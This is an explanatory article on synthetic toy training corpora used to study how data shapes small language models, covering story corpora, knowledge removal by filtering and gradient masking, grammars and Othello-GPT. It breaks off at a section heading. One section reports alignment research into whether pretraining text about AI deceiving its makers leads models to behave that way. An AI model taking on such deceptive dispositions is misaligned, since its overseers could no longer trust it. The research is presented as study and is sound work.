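# Synthetic toy corpora for controlled studies of how data shapes language models

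## What a synthetic toy corpus is and why researchers build one

A synthetic toy corpus is training text that comes entirely from a known procedure. It may consist of simple stories written to a recipe, biographies of invented people, or sequences of symbols from a small world with fixed rules. Researchers train a small language model only on this corpus, then change one property of the text, train another model, and compare the two. They do this to learn how training data shapes what a language model can answer and how it behaves. This is hard to study in ordinary models because their training text is so large and so loosely catalogued that nobody can list what is in it.

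### How a language model learns from text

A language model takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), gives an example with a vocabulary of only four words. After the text "So long and thanks for", the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. It calculates these probabilities from the input using adjustable numbers called parameters. The parameters are random before training, so the model's predictions are worthless at that stage.

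Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict the next token of a large corpus. At every position the training program looks up the probability that the model gave to the token that actually follows, and takes its negative logarithm. The average over a passage of *T* positions is the loss:

$$L = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} -\log p(w_{t+1} \mid w_1, \dots, w_t)$$

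Here *w* stands for a token and *p* for the probability that the model gives it after the preceding tokens. A lower loss is better. If the next word in the example is "all", the loss at that position is −ln 0.44, or about 0.82, and if it is "that", the loss is about 2.53. After each batch of text, a procedure called gradient descent shifts all the parameters slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. Nobody has to label the text, because the right answer at each position is the token that comes next in the corpus. The procedure rewards true statements only where they happen to be the likelier continuation.

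Fine-tuning means training a pretrained model further on a smaller, chosen dataset, often with the same loss. Developers use it, usually together with training on human preferences, to turn a text predictor into an assistant. The stages after pretraining are collectively called post-training.

Pretraining a large language model typically takes between 10<sup>11</sup> and 10<sup>14</sup> tokens (a hundred billion to a hundred trillion), according to *Large Language Models* (2025), a research paper on the use of such models in fundamental physics. Most of this text comes from the web, with unknown content and duplication, and such pretraining is called "web-scale". The open model Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters (Kimi, 2026). By contrast, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, studied how a network learns facts during training using a model with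 about 44 million parameters, roughly sixty thousand times fewer.

### Three conditions, and what they make knowable

In the strict sense, a synthetic toy corpus meets three conditions. First, a known generator, which can be a program, template set, grammar or prompted model, produces all of the text. Second, the researcher has a record of the ground truth, meaning the facts and rules fixed in the generator, and can score the model's answers against it. Third, the researcher trains the model from scratch, starting with random parameters, so none of its behavior can come from earlier training.

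Whoever writes the generator for a toy corpus can look up how often each fact appears, in how many wordings, and how often other sentences contradict it. Suppose a generator invents a woman named Ilse Marrow and draws her birthplace, Quenby, at random from a list of 200 towns. The corpus then gives her birthplace in 100 sentences, such as "Ilse Marrow was born in Quenby," using 40 different wordings. Of these sentences, 95 name Quenby and five, planted on purpose, name Dunmere. An exposure is one appearance of a fact in the training stream, in any wording, so the Quenby fact has 95 exposures, or 190 if training runs through the corpus twice. In a dataset described in *Physics of Language Models* (2024), the wording varies so much that a thousand exposures to one person's details will almost never include the same biography twice.

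From these counts, the researcher can calculate in advance the loss that different degrees of learning would produce. Assume that every town name is one token. A model that has learned only that people come from one of 200 towns gives each town a probability of 1/200, so its loss on the town name is ln 200, or about 5.30. A model that has also learned how often each town is given for Ilse assigns 0.95 to Quenby and 0.05 to Dunmere, and its average loss is about 0.20. A model can get below 0.20 on these sentences only if it has memorised them individually or found some cue in the wording that distinguishes the false ones from the true ones.

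A chance baseline is the score of a model that only reproduces the frequencies of its training data. With frequencies taken over the whole population, the baseline is 5.30, and a model that beats it has learned something about Ilse. The baseline is 0.20 when only the statements about Ilse are counted, and beating it requires the model to do more than copy the mixture of those statements. Zucchet and colleagues use the population-wide version, which they call the "no knowledge" baseline. They also hold out some sentence templates for each person, so that a model cannot score well on those templates by remembering a sentence.

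None of this arithmetic can be done for web text. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) illustrate the difficulty with a question about Abraham Lincoln's birthplace. A model pretrained on the internet may name the correct city because it learned the fact from a biography, or because its training text contained the same question and answer. Deleting the question and retraining would not show which, because the corpus might still contain the question in French or broken English, or a similar one about where Lincoln grew up. Jurafsky and Martin call the general problem data contamination, which occurs when test material gets into the training set and inflates the score.

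Outsiders often cannot begin the search. *What Carries Forward?* (2026), an audit of what developers disclose about pretraining, covers 41 selected model entries. It classes 27 as open weights, meaning anyone can download the parameters, and only 14 as open source or reproducible.

### Three families of corpora

Toy corpora fall into three broad families. The first is simple stories, such as those in *TinyStories*, for which Eldan and Li (2023) asked large models to write with a small child's vocabulary. The second is invented biographies. Allen-Zhu and Li, for example, used a program that draws a birth date, university, employer and other details for each fictitious person and puts them into sentence templates. The third is rule-governed worlds, whose text need not be English. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, for example, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) generate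 random walks through a network of hidden steps and spell out each step with a context-free grammar, a set of rewriting rules that expand symbols into sequences.

Story corpora only partly meet the conditions, because another language model writes the text. Eldan and Li know from their prompts that a given story had to contain the words "decorate", "thunder" and "ancient" and had to end badly. But OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the sentences, and nobody decided beforehand what the stories would imply about thunder, mothers or sharing, so there is no list of facts to score against. The stories can also pick up whatever those two models learned from their own training text, including patterns from the web.

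Researchers can fix this for a few chosen facts. *LECAT* (2026) trained small models from scratch on synthetic text, with statements inserted at regular intervals saying that "valins" are poor and "pezzdens" are fast. Both categories are made up. The ground truth is exact for these two categories but remains vague for everything else in the corpus.

### What toy corpora are easily confused with

Most synthetic training text today is made for another purpose, to train useful models. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) defines such data broadly, as text from "pre-existing models or automated pipelines", and arrives at roughly 30 percent as the share of rephrased text to mix with web text. Both lines of work go back to TinyStories. *BeyondWeb* (2025), which concerns synthetic text for pretraining on trillions of tokens, credits TinyStories with the initial evidence that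 the approach could work.

Synthetic toy corpora differ from synthetic datasets for training general-purpose models in what their developers want to find out, not in the size of the models trained on them. For *It's All Training* (2026), the company PleIAs trained a range of models on its fully synthetic SYNTH dataset, and the smallest has 56 million parameters, well within toy range. PleIAs tested whether its text produces better general-purpose models than filtered web data for the same amount of computation, and reports that it does. Testing this requires benchmarks, but not a record of how often each fact occurs and in what words. Without such a record, researchers can learn little from a SYNTH model about why it gives a particular answer.

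A related practice is to train an already pretrained model further on invented documents. *Technical Manual for Toolkit for Confidence-Corpus Consistency, Corpus Absorption and Rule Learning* (2026) describes software for doing this with models of about a hundred million to one and a half billion parameters. The invented text can be as well documented as any toy corpus, but the model doesn't start blank. If it readily accepts an invented claim, the reason may be the documents or the claim's resemblance to something from pretraining, and the experimenter can't inspect the pretraining data fact by fact. Mixed designs have a similar limit even when the model is trained from scratch. *Heterogeneity in Formal Linguistic Competence of Language Models* (2026) reports training a 124-million-parameter model this way, but only 1 percent of the corpus was synthetic and the rest was web text.

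Small natural corpora are the third source of confusion. The best known is from the BabyLM Challenge, which *Different Corpora, Different Skills?* (2026) describes as a testbed, motivated by child development, for small models trained on equal amounts of text. Its version at the 100-million-word scale draws on collections of real human language, including CHILDES, the British National Corpus and Switchboard. Researchers can search all of such a corpus, which is an advantage over the web. But it has no generator, so they cannot change one fact and regenerate the rest.

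Large public corpora have the same limitation. According to the same technical manual, the Pythia models all trained on the same public data in the same order, and researchers have used them to relate a model's performance to the frequency of terms in pretraining. Counting terms approximates counting facts fairly well, but a search for "Lincoln" misses a sentence that refers to him only as "the sixteenth president".

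### The question about lasting tendencies

Much of the work on toy corpora concerns facts and reasoning. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend, also ask whether pretraining text gives a model lasting dispositions. A disposition is a consistent tendency to choose one kind of response over another when the model could give either. The web contains much writing about AI, including fiction in which machines deceive their makers. A model that has learned to predict such writing, and is then told to play an AI assistant, might behave the way that writing portrays AI. Post-training might remove this tendency or only hide it.

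Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this on models of realistic size in *Alignment Pretraining* by varying how much pretraining text discusses well-behaved or badly behaved AI. Each run took about 20,000 hours of computation on H100 data-centre chips, or more than two years on a single chip. This was too much computation for them to repeat runs with different random seeds, the starting values that determine the initial parameters and the order of the data.

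Such randomness matters less when the measured effect is large. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu, 2025) reports that it alone can move benchmark accuracy by 2 to 4 percent in models of 1.3 billion parameters. A difference of a few points between two single runs could therefore be due to chance, though a very large difference probably isn't. Cost can also force a change of design. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) examined whether selected pretraining data could steer how a 32-billion-parameter model generalises. Training a model from scratch for each selection was too expensive, so the researchers started from a half-trained model, with everything it had already learned.

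Confounding is another problem, and more money would not remove it. Tice and colleagues tested the effect of removing web text about AI from pretraining. Their blocklist flagged 9.3 percent of the data, which they replaced by resampling the remaining documents. This kept the corpus at 500 billion tokens, of which 453.5 billion were unique, so the filtered model was trained on less text about AI but also on more repeated text. The repetition seems unlikely to explain much, but the comparison alone cannot rule it out. Post-training was a further complication because the team's safety examples at that stage dealt largely with misuse, such as requests for dangerous information, whereas their pretraining documents dealt with deception and the pursuit of power. They acknowledge that this mismatch makes it hard to compare the two kinds of training directly.

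With a toy corpus, a researcher can change one property, leave the rest alone, and repeat the experiment many times at low cost. Eldan and Li usually trained a model in less than a day on a single graphics processor. Zucchet and colleagues averaged their main learning curves over five seeds. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2026) estimates that a run with 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens costs roughly $100,000, and that a run on a synthetic task costs a hundredth to a thousandth as much.

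Allen-Zhu compares such experiments to the frictionless planes of physics, which reveal a law by removing everything that obscures it. The comparison holds only partly, because physicists can calculate the effect of friction, but no one has an equation for how web text would change a toy result. It is somewhat encouraging that Allen-Zhu later found his small-scale predictions largely held in models of up to 8 billion parameters, although those predictions were about the network's design, not its training text.

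Toy corpora for studying dispositions are even more idealised. Askin and colleagues give every task in their artificial world two coherent answers and label one of them "misaligned", though it is no worse than the other and harms no one. They can then measure exactly how a trained preference for that answer spreads from one task to another.

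## Generated story corpora

In 2023, small language models of about 125 million parameters, such as the smallest version of GPT-2, rarely produced consistent English for more than a few words, even after long training on web text. Eldan and Li saw two possible reasons. English might be too complex for a model of that size, or the training text might cover too much, so that the model has to store facts from every discipline while it is still learning grammar. To find out, they built TinyStories, a corpus that keeps the grammar, everyday facts and simple reasoning of ordinary English but drops most of the breadth.

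### The TinyStories recipe

Eldan and Li collected about 1,500 basic words, roughly the vocabulary of a three- or four-year-old, and sorted them into nouns, verbs and adjectives. For each story they randomly drew one word of each kind and a subset of story features, such as a dialogue, a plot twist, a bad ending or a moral. They put these into a fixed prompt that also asked for very simple words, and GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 wrote the story. Given "decorate", "thunder", "ancient" and a bad ending, GPT-3.5 wrote about a girl named Lily who decorates her room in an ancient house, until a thunderstorm brings the roof down on the decorations.

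The random words are meant to make the stories more varied. Eldan and Li found that a model asked only for children's stories repeats itself heavily, even at a high temperature, which makes its word choices more random. Including three unrelated words leads it to plots it would otherwise seldom produce. If the three word lists were equally long, they would allow 125 million combinations.

A second version, TinyStories-Instruct, puts instructions before each story: words to include, a sentence to include, a list of features, a short summary, or some mixture of these. Because Eldan and Li controlled the mixture, they could build a variant in which no story had both a word list and a summary. They trained a 33-million-parameter model on this variant, then prompted it with both, and it produced a story that followed both.

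### What the small models could do

Eldan and Li trained models of roughly 1 to 80 million parameters. For the main test they wrote about 50 story openings, most of which break off in mid-sentence, and had each model continue every opening ten times. GPT-4 graded the continuations as if a pupil had written them, for grammar, creativity and consistency with the opening. In one opening, a girl called Lucy climbs a ladder in a park, the ladder falls, and a ranger sees her stuck at the top and shouts something. GPT-4 gave these grades out of ten to single continuations:

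| Model | Grammar | Creativity | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1M parameters, 8 layers | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| 2.5M, 8 layers | 5 | 6 | 3 |
| 8.3M, 8 layers | 7 | 5 | 5 |
| 28M, 8 layers | 9 | 6 | 9 |
| 21M, 1 layer | 8 | 3 | 7 |
| 33M, 2 layers | 7 | 6 | 4 |

In the smallest model's version, Lucy offers to help and the two go off to the park. In the 28-million-parameter model's version, the ranger lifts her down. GPT-4's grades are rough. It gave a seven for consistency to the one-layer model's continuation, in which Lucy climbs the ladder and rescues Lucy. Averaging over many continuations evens out such errors, but it would not remove a systematic bias. GPT-4 had written some of the training stories, so it may have favoured models that imitated its style.

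The average grade for grammar levelled off early in training and at small model sizes, while consistency and creativity needed larger models. The largest model, with about 80 million parameters, got almost perfect grades for grammar and consistency, but its creativity grade was well below that of GPT-4's own stories.

Shorter prompts tested facts and reasoning. When asked whether cows can fly, the eight-layer models with up to 8.3 million parameters answered with some form of yes, while the 28-million-parameter model answered no. In another prompt, Lily likes cats and dogs, her mother won't let her have a dog, and "so instead" she asks for something. In the 28-million-parameter model's continuation, she asks her father for a cat. In the continuation by GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, her parents bring home a Chihuahua.

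Width, the number of values a model uses to represent each token, and depth, its number of layers, had different effects. A one-layer model got some facts right but failed every prompt that required it to keep track of who had what. A deeper model with a width of 64 got no facts right but sometimes kept track correctly. In a pair of models with a width of 768, a second layer raised the consistency grade from 6.38 to 7.78 and the grammar grade from 7.13 to 7.77. Eldan and Li call these findings preliminary.

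To test whether the models were reciting their training data, Eldan and Li cut 100 training stories after about 40 percent of the text and had the models finish them. The new endings usually differed from the originals, and most of their four- and five-word sequences appeared nowhere in the training data. This rules out copying, even with the names changed, but the models may still have reused plots, which Eldan and Li say they could not measure.

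The results are now dated, and the main comparison was with GPT-2 XL, which was already four years old in 2023. But researchers still use the method. *Multilingual TinyStories* (2026) extends it to 17 Indian and neighbouring languages, for models of 10 to 200 million parameters, and *TF3-RO-50M* (2026) describes small Romanian models trained from scratch on generated moral tales.

### Whether simple language is the reason

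Eldan and Li's hypothesis was about the breadth of the corpus. Later writers often credited the simplicity of the language, reasoning that short sentences and familiar words help a small model learn, much as they help a child. Eldan and Li do not claim this. A corpus can be easy to read without being narrow, and vice versa, but TinyStories is both.

Lee and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2025), in *Readability ≠ Learnability*, separated the two. They rebuilt the recipe with an openly available model, Llama 3.1 8B, and produced two corpora from nearly the same prompt. For LlamaTales-Jr the prompt asked for children's stories and used the child's word list. For LlamaTales-GRE it asked for stories for college-educated adults and drew on the vocabulary of the GRE, an American admission test for graduate study. The story features and their frequencies stayed the same. A larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, graded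 the readability and coherence of both corpora and of FineWeb, a filtered collection of web pages:

| Measure | LlamaTales-Jr | LlamaTales-GRE | FineWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| School grade by the Flesch–Kincaid formula | 2.2 | 9.6 | 10.7 |
| Readability grade (higher is easier) | 92.7 | 64.8 | 68.2 |
| Coherence grade (higher is better) | 89.5 | 94.4 | 77.4 |

The adult stories are thus about as hard to read as web pages. Lee and Berg-Kirkpatrick trained models of up to 33 million parameters for ten passes over about a billion tokens of each corpus, then had them continue excerpts from held-out text of the same kind. The largest model trained on adult stories scored about as well on them as Llama 3.1 70B did, and about as well as its counterpart did on children's stories. These results count against the idea that readability is what matters, because if it were, the models trained on adult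 stories should have done badly.

The adult-story models also exceeded a coherence score of 85 after one pass through the data, sooner than the other models. This difference means little because the adult stories were more coherent to begin with.

A coherence score of 85 is 90 percent of the score the adult corpus itself received, but 95 percent of the score the children's corpus received. The experiment does show that hard words and long sentences were no obstacle.

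Lee and Berg-Kirkpatrick propose another predictor, which they call statistical simplicity. They count the distinct n-grams, or sequences of *n* consecutive tokens, in a sample of 100 million tokens. The fewer there are, the more the text repeats itself and the easier it is to predict. They compare this count with a learnability ratio:

$$\text{learnability} = \frac{\text{coherence of the model's output}}{\text{coherence of its training text}}$$

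Models trained on the generated corpora, which have few distinct three-token sequences, reached ratios close to 1, while models trained on web text, which has many more, stayed well below 1. LlamaTales-GRE was much easier to learn than FineWeb, although the two are similarly hard to read.

The evidence against readability is stronger than the evidence for n-gram diversity. Lee and Berg-Kirkpatrick varied readability while holding the recipe fixed, but did not do the same for diversity. Their corpora form two clusters, generated text and web text, which also differ in genre, noise and number of authors, and any of these could explain the gap. A generated corpus with as many distinct sequences as web text would be a better test.

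Because their training text was narrow, the models did well only on prompts from their own corpus, and those trained on adult stories did poorly even on LlamaTales-Jr openings. High coherence on familiar prompts is therefore weak evidence of general ability.

### Different tests, different winners

A corpus that does better on one measure, such as coherence, can do worse on another. *Rethinking the Role of Text Complexity in Language Model Pretraining* (Velasco and Roque, 2025) used Llama 3.1 8B to rewrite 2 billion tokens of educational web pages in simpler language, paragraph by paragraph, while keeping the content roughly constant. It then trained models of 28 to 500 million parameters on either the original or the simplified text. As the models got smaller, their predictions worsened much less on the simplified text. This is consistent with the readability explanation, but the rewriting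 also made the text more regular, cutting the number of distinct words from 5.23 million to 2.76 million.

After fine-tuning on seven language tasks, the two groups of models performed about equally well. Without fine-tuning, the models trained on simplified text did better on grammar, and those trained on the original text did better on world knowledge and on entity tracking, which tests whether a model can follow objects through a series of changes. Velasco and Roque pretrained with a single random seed, so small differences may be due to chance.

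*Different Corpora, Different Skills?* reports a similar split with much larger differences. It compares the 1911 *Encyclopaedia Britannica* with the BabyLM corpus of speech, dialogue and simple text. Neither is a toy corpus, but the researchers matched the word counts and the training procedure. They tested grammar with BLiMP, a set of sentence pairs in which the model should give the grammatical sentence the higher probability. They tested entity tracking with texts that describe operations on objects in boxes, where the model has to pick the correct final state.

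Models trained on BabyLM scored higher on BLiMP than those trained on *Britannica* in all 20 comparisons, which covered several kinds of model, two corpus sizes and two seeds. On entity tracking, the *Britannica* models scored higher in 18 of the 20. The results are clearest for 58-million-parameter models that learned partly by imitating larger models trained on the same corpus. At 10 million words, the BabyLM models led by 7.6 percentage points on BLiMP and trailed by 19.6 on entity tracking. At 37 million words, they led by 10.6 on BLiMP and trailed by 4.9 on entity tracking. The entity-tracking gap is less stable than the BLiMP gap. Among 58-million-parameter models trained on 10 million words without the imitation step, the *Britannica* model led on entity tracking by 3 points with one seed and trailed by 6.5 with the other.

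Document length may be part of the reason. The average *Britannica* article has over a thousand words, and the average BabyLM document has fewer than nine, which leaves little room for one sentence to build on another. But the two corpora also differ in subject, period and style, so the study cannot isolate the effect of length, whereas a generator could vary length and keep the rest fixed.

### Setting story properties by prompt

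SimpleStories gives researchers more of this kind of control. In *Parameterized Synthetic Text Generation with SimpleStories*, Finke, Sreedhara and colleagues (2025) criticized TinyStories mainly for being formulaic and unlabeled. The phrase "once upon a time" appeared in 59 percent of the stories, and without labels, researchers couldn't select stories about a given subject. Finke and colleagues also found duplicates, garbled characters and some graphic violence.

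Their replacement has about 2 million stories in English and 2 million in Japanese, all generated by GPT-4o mini. Each prompt specifies a theme (such as responsibility), a topic (secret societies), a style (lyric) and a narrative feature (inner monologue). Half the prompts also specify a grammatical feature, and a third give the writer a persona, such as a pedant or "someone evil". To vary the openings, the prompt sets the part of speech and initial letter of the first word. The themes include cooperation, betrayal, deception and scheming, which Finke and colleagues chose with alignment research in mind.

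The new stories are more varied than those in TinyStories. Their most frequent four-word phrase, "took a deep breath", occurs in 7.5 percent of them. GPT-4o mini, as judge, rated them much more diverse in style and content, with no significant difference in simplicity.

The models trained on SimpleStories also improved, but the largest reported gains came from changing the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. GPT-2's tokenizer has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, most of them useless for children's stories, and Finke and colleagues built one with 4,096. With the same corpus and architecture, the new tokenizer raised coherence by 26.7 points out of 100 and overall quality by 27.5. Their best model has 35 million parameters and outscored a TinyStories model with 68 million. But it used the new tokenizer, and they did not build a matching one for TinyStories, so that comparison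 cannot show how much the stories themselves contributed.

The labels are useful but imprecise. Given a story and the full list of topics, GPT-4o mini picked the right topic 49 percent of the time. It identified the right theme 22.5 percent of the time, the narrative feature 15.5 percent and the style 14.5 percent. With 48 topics and 23 styles, these rates are far above guessing, and some errors are harmless because the topic list contains both "outer space" and "space exploration". But a label records what the prompt asked for, not everything in the story, so deleting every story labelled "deception" would leave in the lies that GPT-4o mini wrote into stories without that label, such as ones about friendship or pirates.

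### Removing what a label marks

With known labels, researchers can study how to keep a piece of knowledge out of a model. Developers would like to keep out knowledge such as the biology needed to make weapons. The obvious method is filtering, or deleting documents on the subject before training. No classifier finds all such documents on the web, and nobody knows exactly how many it has missed. With a toy corpus, researchers can hide a chosen share of the labels and measure the consequences.

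In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) studied how to remove material from a language model, using a 28-million-parameter model and stories of the TinyStories type. The material to remove, called the forget set, was every story that mentioned a forest, tree or woodland, about 20 percent of the data. All other stories formed the retain set. A successful method leaves the model with high loss on the forget set and low loss on the retain set.

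Gradient routing restricts which parameters a given piece of text can change, whereas in ordinary training any token can change any parameter. Cloud and colleagues added extra neurons to some of the model's layers and trained the model from scratch. On selected tokens in the labelled forest stories, they slowed or reversed the updates to the original neurons in those layers to concentrate the learning in the extra ones. They then deleted the extra neurons and briefly fine-tuned the model on retain stories to repair the damage.

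When every forest story was labelled, filtering best resisted the researchers' attempts to restore the knowledge by retraining on 64 forest stories. Whenever some labels were missing, gradient routing removed more of the knowledge than filtering did, both before and after this retraining. Gradient routing also led to a higher loss on the retain set, and this loss grew as the researchers routed more text.

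Cloud and colleagues attribute the advantage to what they call absorption. Once the extra neurons help predict labelled forest stories, they also help predict the unlabelled ones. This reduces the prediction error on those stories, so training changes the rest of the network less. Removing the extra neurons therefore also removes much of what the network learned from the unlabelled stories.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed this into Selective Gradient Masking and tested it on a cleaner split. They had Claude 3 Haiku translate TinyStories into Spanish and trained a 64-million-parameter model on 1.2 billion tokens of English and Spanish stories, with the aim of removing the Spanish. In each block of the network they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 2,048 hidden units for Spanish. The training procedure then depended on the label:

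- Text labelled as Spanish updated only the reserved parameters.
- Text labelled as English, a quarter of the English stories, passed through the network with the reserved parameters switched off, so that the model learned to work without them.
- Unlabelled text, which included the other English stories and whatever share of the Spanish the researchers chose to hide, trained the whole network as usual.

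After training they set the reserved parameters to zero.

When the filter missed even a little Spanish, the model's loss on Spanish dropped quickly. With 1 percent of the Spanish unlabelled, Selective Gradient Masking ended with almost the same Spanish loss as a perfect filter. It did worse on English, ending at a loss that the 99 percent filter had reached about four-fifths of the way through training.

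To measure how much hidden Spanish still got into the rest of the network, Shilov and colleagues trained ordinary models on all the English and varying amounts of Spanish. This told them how much Spanish an ordinary model needs to reach a given loss. Leakage is that amount divided by the amount of unlabelled Spanish in the masked run. With 20 percent of the Spanish unlabelled, the model saw 144 million such tokens and ended up with the Spanish loss of an ordinary model that had seen 965,000:

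$$\text{leakage} = \frac{965{,}000}{144{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.007$$

Filtering has a leakage of 1 by definition, because a filtered model learns normally from everything the filter misses. In the 64-million-parameter model, leakage stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 with up to 40 percent of the Spanish unlabelled. Leakage fell consistently as models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters. The trend is encouraging but covers only an eightfold range of sizes. Spanish and English also share few words, which probably makes them easier to separate than dangerous and harmless biology.

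Shilov and colleagues then tested the method on real text with real labelling errors. They trained a 254-million-parameter model on 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia and tried to remove its knowledge of biology, using topic labels from Wikipedia's own classifier. They compared masking with two filters, a weak one that deleted the biology articles and a strict one that also deleted articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. At any given loss on general topics, masking left the model with a higher loss on biology than either filter did.

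The masked model also ended with a slightly higher loss on general topics than an unfiltered model, a penalty that Shilov and colleagues put at 5 percent of the computation in one place and 6 percent in another. Both filtered models ended with a lower loss than the unfiltered model, since their whole training budget went to the remaining subjects.

They also measured how much new biology text it took to bring each model's biology loss back to the unfiltered level. The masked and strictly filtered models each needed 92 million tokens, and the weakly filtered one needed 85 million. A model that had learned biology normally and then gone through a standard unlearning method needed only 13 million. The masked model seems to have resisted retraining partly because it was slightly weaker overall. Its advantage over a weakly filtered model stopped early to match its general loss disappeared in the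 later stages of retraining. All these results are measurements of loss, and the models were too small to test for dangerous abilities.

Later work suggests that filtering is more effective than these comparisons imply. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical knowledge from models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters trained on web text. They filtered individual tokens as well as whole documents. At the largest size, an unfiltered model needed only about 1/7,000 of the computation to match the token-filtered model's medical loss, and about 1/30 to match the document-filtered model's. Both kinds of filtering became more effective with scale. Even a poor classifier worked well, given enough computation, if they set it to delete more text, including some harmless text. The Spanish experiment did not allow for this remedy, because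 its filter missed a fixed share of the Spanish. Masking therefore looks most useful where a stricter filter would delete too much text worth keeping.

### What the writing model adds

The Spanish labels were exact because every story existed in two versions and the researchers knew which was which. Most properties of a generated story are less clear-cut. The forest experiment labeled stories by keyword, so a story about an oak or a pile of leaves counted as retain text unless it contained one of the keywords.

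Generated stories contain facts that nobody chose to include. Eldan and Li asked their models what language people speak in France. A four-layer model with 33 million parameters answered French, and the 28-million-parameter model answered English. The recipe for the stories doesn't mention France, so whatever the models learned about it came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

Generated stories also have stylistic habits, and a better prompt may only replace them with others. SimpleStories has far fewer stories that begin "once upon a time", but its characters keep feeling "a spark of" or "a rush of" something, phrases that appear nowhere in the prompt. Such habits show up in the trained model. Finke and colleagues examined which tokens most strongly predict which others in a one-layer model trained on TinyStories, and the strongest link ran from the start of a story to "once". Garbled characters accounted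 for 6 to 10 percent of the strongest links. Near-identical openings also distort exposure counts, because a thousand stories that share a first sentence offer much less variety than their number suggests.

Some faults show up only when someone checks the totals. *Multilingual TinyStories* lists 4,870 Manipuri stories totaling 71,024 tokens, or fewer than 15 tokens per story, whereas its Gujarati stories average about 770. There was probably an error in writing the stories or in counting their tokens, but the totals alone do not show which.

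## Worlds built from explicit rules

Unlike a story corpus, a rule-governed world is generated by explicit rules that determine which sequences are correct, including sequences the generator has never produced. The rules of chess, for example, determine which moves are legal in a position that no one has ever reached. Researchers can therefore withhold part of the world from training and test the model on it. A model that has learned the rules will succeed on the withheld part, where memorised examples alone are not enough. However, a model may instead have learned a shortcut that gives the right answer in most withheld cases but goes badly wrong in the rest.

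### Context-free grammars

Each rewriting rule in a context-free grammar replaces one hidden symbol with a sequence of symbols, and the rewriting goes on until only visible words are left. A small example has four hidden symbols, S (sentence), NP (noun phrase), VP (verb phrase) and N (noun):

- S → NP VP
- NP → "the" N, or "the" N "that" VP
- VP → "sleeps", or "sees" NP
- N → "dog", or "cat"

"Context-free" means that a rule applies to its symbol regardless of the surrounding symbols. The grammar can produce "the dog sleeps" with the shorter option for NP, and "the cat that sees the dog sleeps" with the longer one. The longer sentence also ends with "the dog sleeps", but it is the cat that sleeps. A noun phrase can contain a verb phrase and vice versa, so sentences can nest to any depth, and a researcher can train a model on shallow sentences and test it on deeper ones. The grammar also excludes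 strings such as "the dog that sleeps", which has no main verb. If each rule is given a probability, the grammar becomes probabilistic and, as *Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages* (2025) explains, also defines how likely each sequence is.

Allen-Zhu and Li trained GPT-type models on much harder grammars, with sentences of hundreds of tokens and the same kind of local ambiguity. The models learned to produce correct sentences, but they could cope with a faulty beginning only when errors were added to the pretraining data. Other researchers use grammars to study source labels, to spell out the steps of artificial tasks, or to train a model on abstract sequences before it sees language.

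### Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players place discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs change colour. A transcript lists only the squares played, so working out whether the next move is legal requires tracking every colour change.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a model called Othello-GPT on transcripts of Othello games, without showing it the board or the rules. The model has 8 layers and a width of 512, or roughly 25 million parameters, and its vocabulary consists of the 60 squares where players can place a disc. They trained one version on about 112,000 tournament games and another on 20 million games of random legal moves. On held-out games of the same kind, the tournament version's top prediction was illegal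 5.17 percent of the time and the random version's 0.01 percent, compared with 93.29 percent for an untrained model.

Memorisation can't explain the low error rate. Othello has four possible opening moves, and Li and colleagues trained another model on 20 million games that used only three of them. This removed a quarter of all possible games, yet the error rate was still 0.02 percent.

Much of the random version's advantage seems to come from having almost 180 times as many games, rather than from skilled players avoiding many legal moves in the tournament version. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) trained seven kinds of model on different amounts of the same data. With 20,000 games of each kind, GPT-2's predictions were illegal 17.7 percent of the time after training on tournament games and 26.8 percent after training on random ones. The other six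 kinds of model also did better with tournament games when trained on this many games. The comparison isn't quite fair, since each model was tested on the kind of games it was trained on, and tournament play may be easier to predict.

Li and colleagues also examined whether Othello-GPT represents the board internally. They trained probes, which are small classifiers, without changing the model. A probe takes as input activations, the numbers that one of the model's layers computes after a given series of moves. It learns to classify a particular square as empty, black or white, using correct labels from a simple program. If it succeeds on new positions, the activations must contain information about the board.

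The best probes had two layers and misread 1.7 percent of squares in the random version and 9.4 percent in the tournament version. On an untrained network, the error was at least 25 percent. Linear probes, which can only take weighted sums of the activations, never got below 20 percent. The follow-up *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found that this was largely because of how the discs were labeled. As Yuan and Søgaard recount, the error of linear probes fell below 10 percent when they classified discs as "mine" or "yours", relative to the player about to move.

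A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. Li and colleagues therefore altered the activations until the probe's output changed for one square, then compared the model's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 0.12 errors per position, counting both legal moves left out and illegal moves included, compared with 2.68 when the activations were left unaltered. The method worked equally well on boards that no legal game can reach. The representation of the board therefore helps determine which moves this model predicts.

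### Near-perfect prediction without a world

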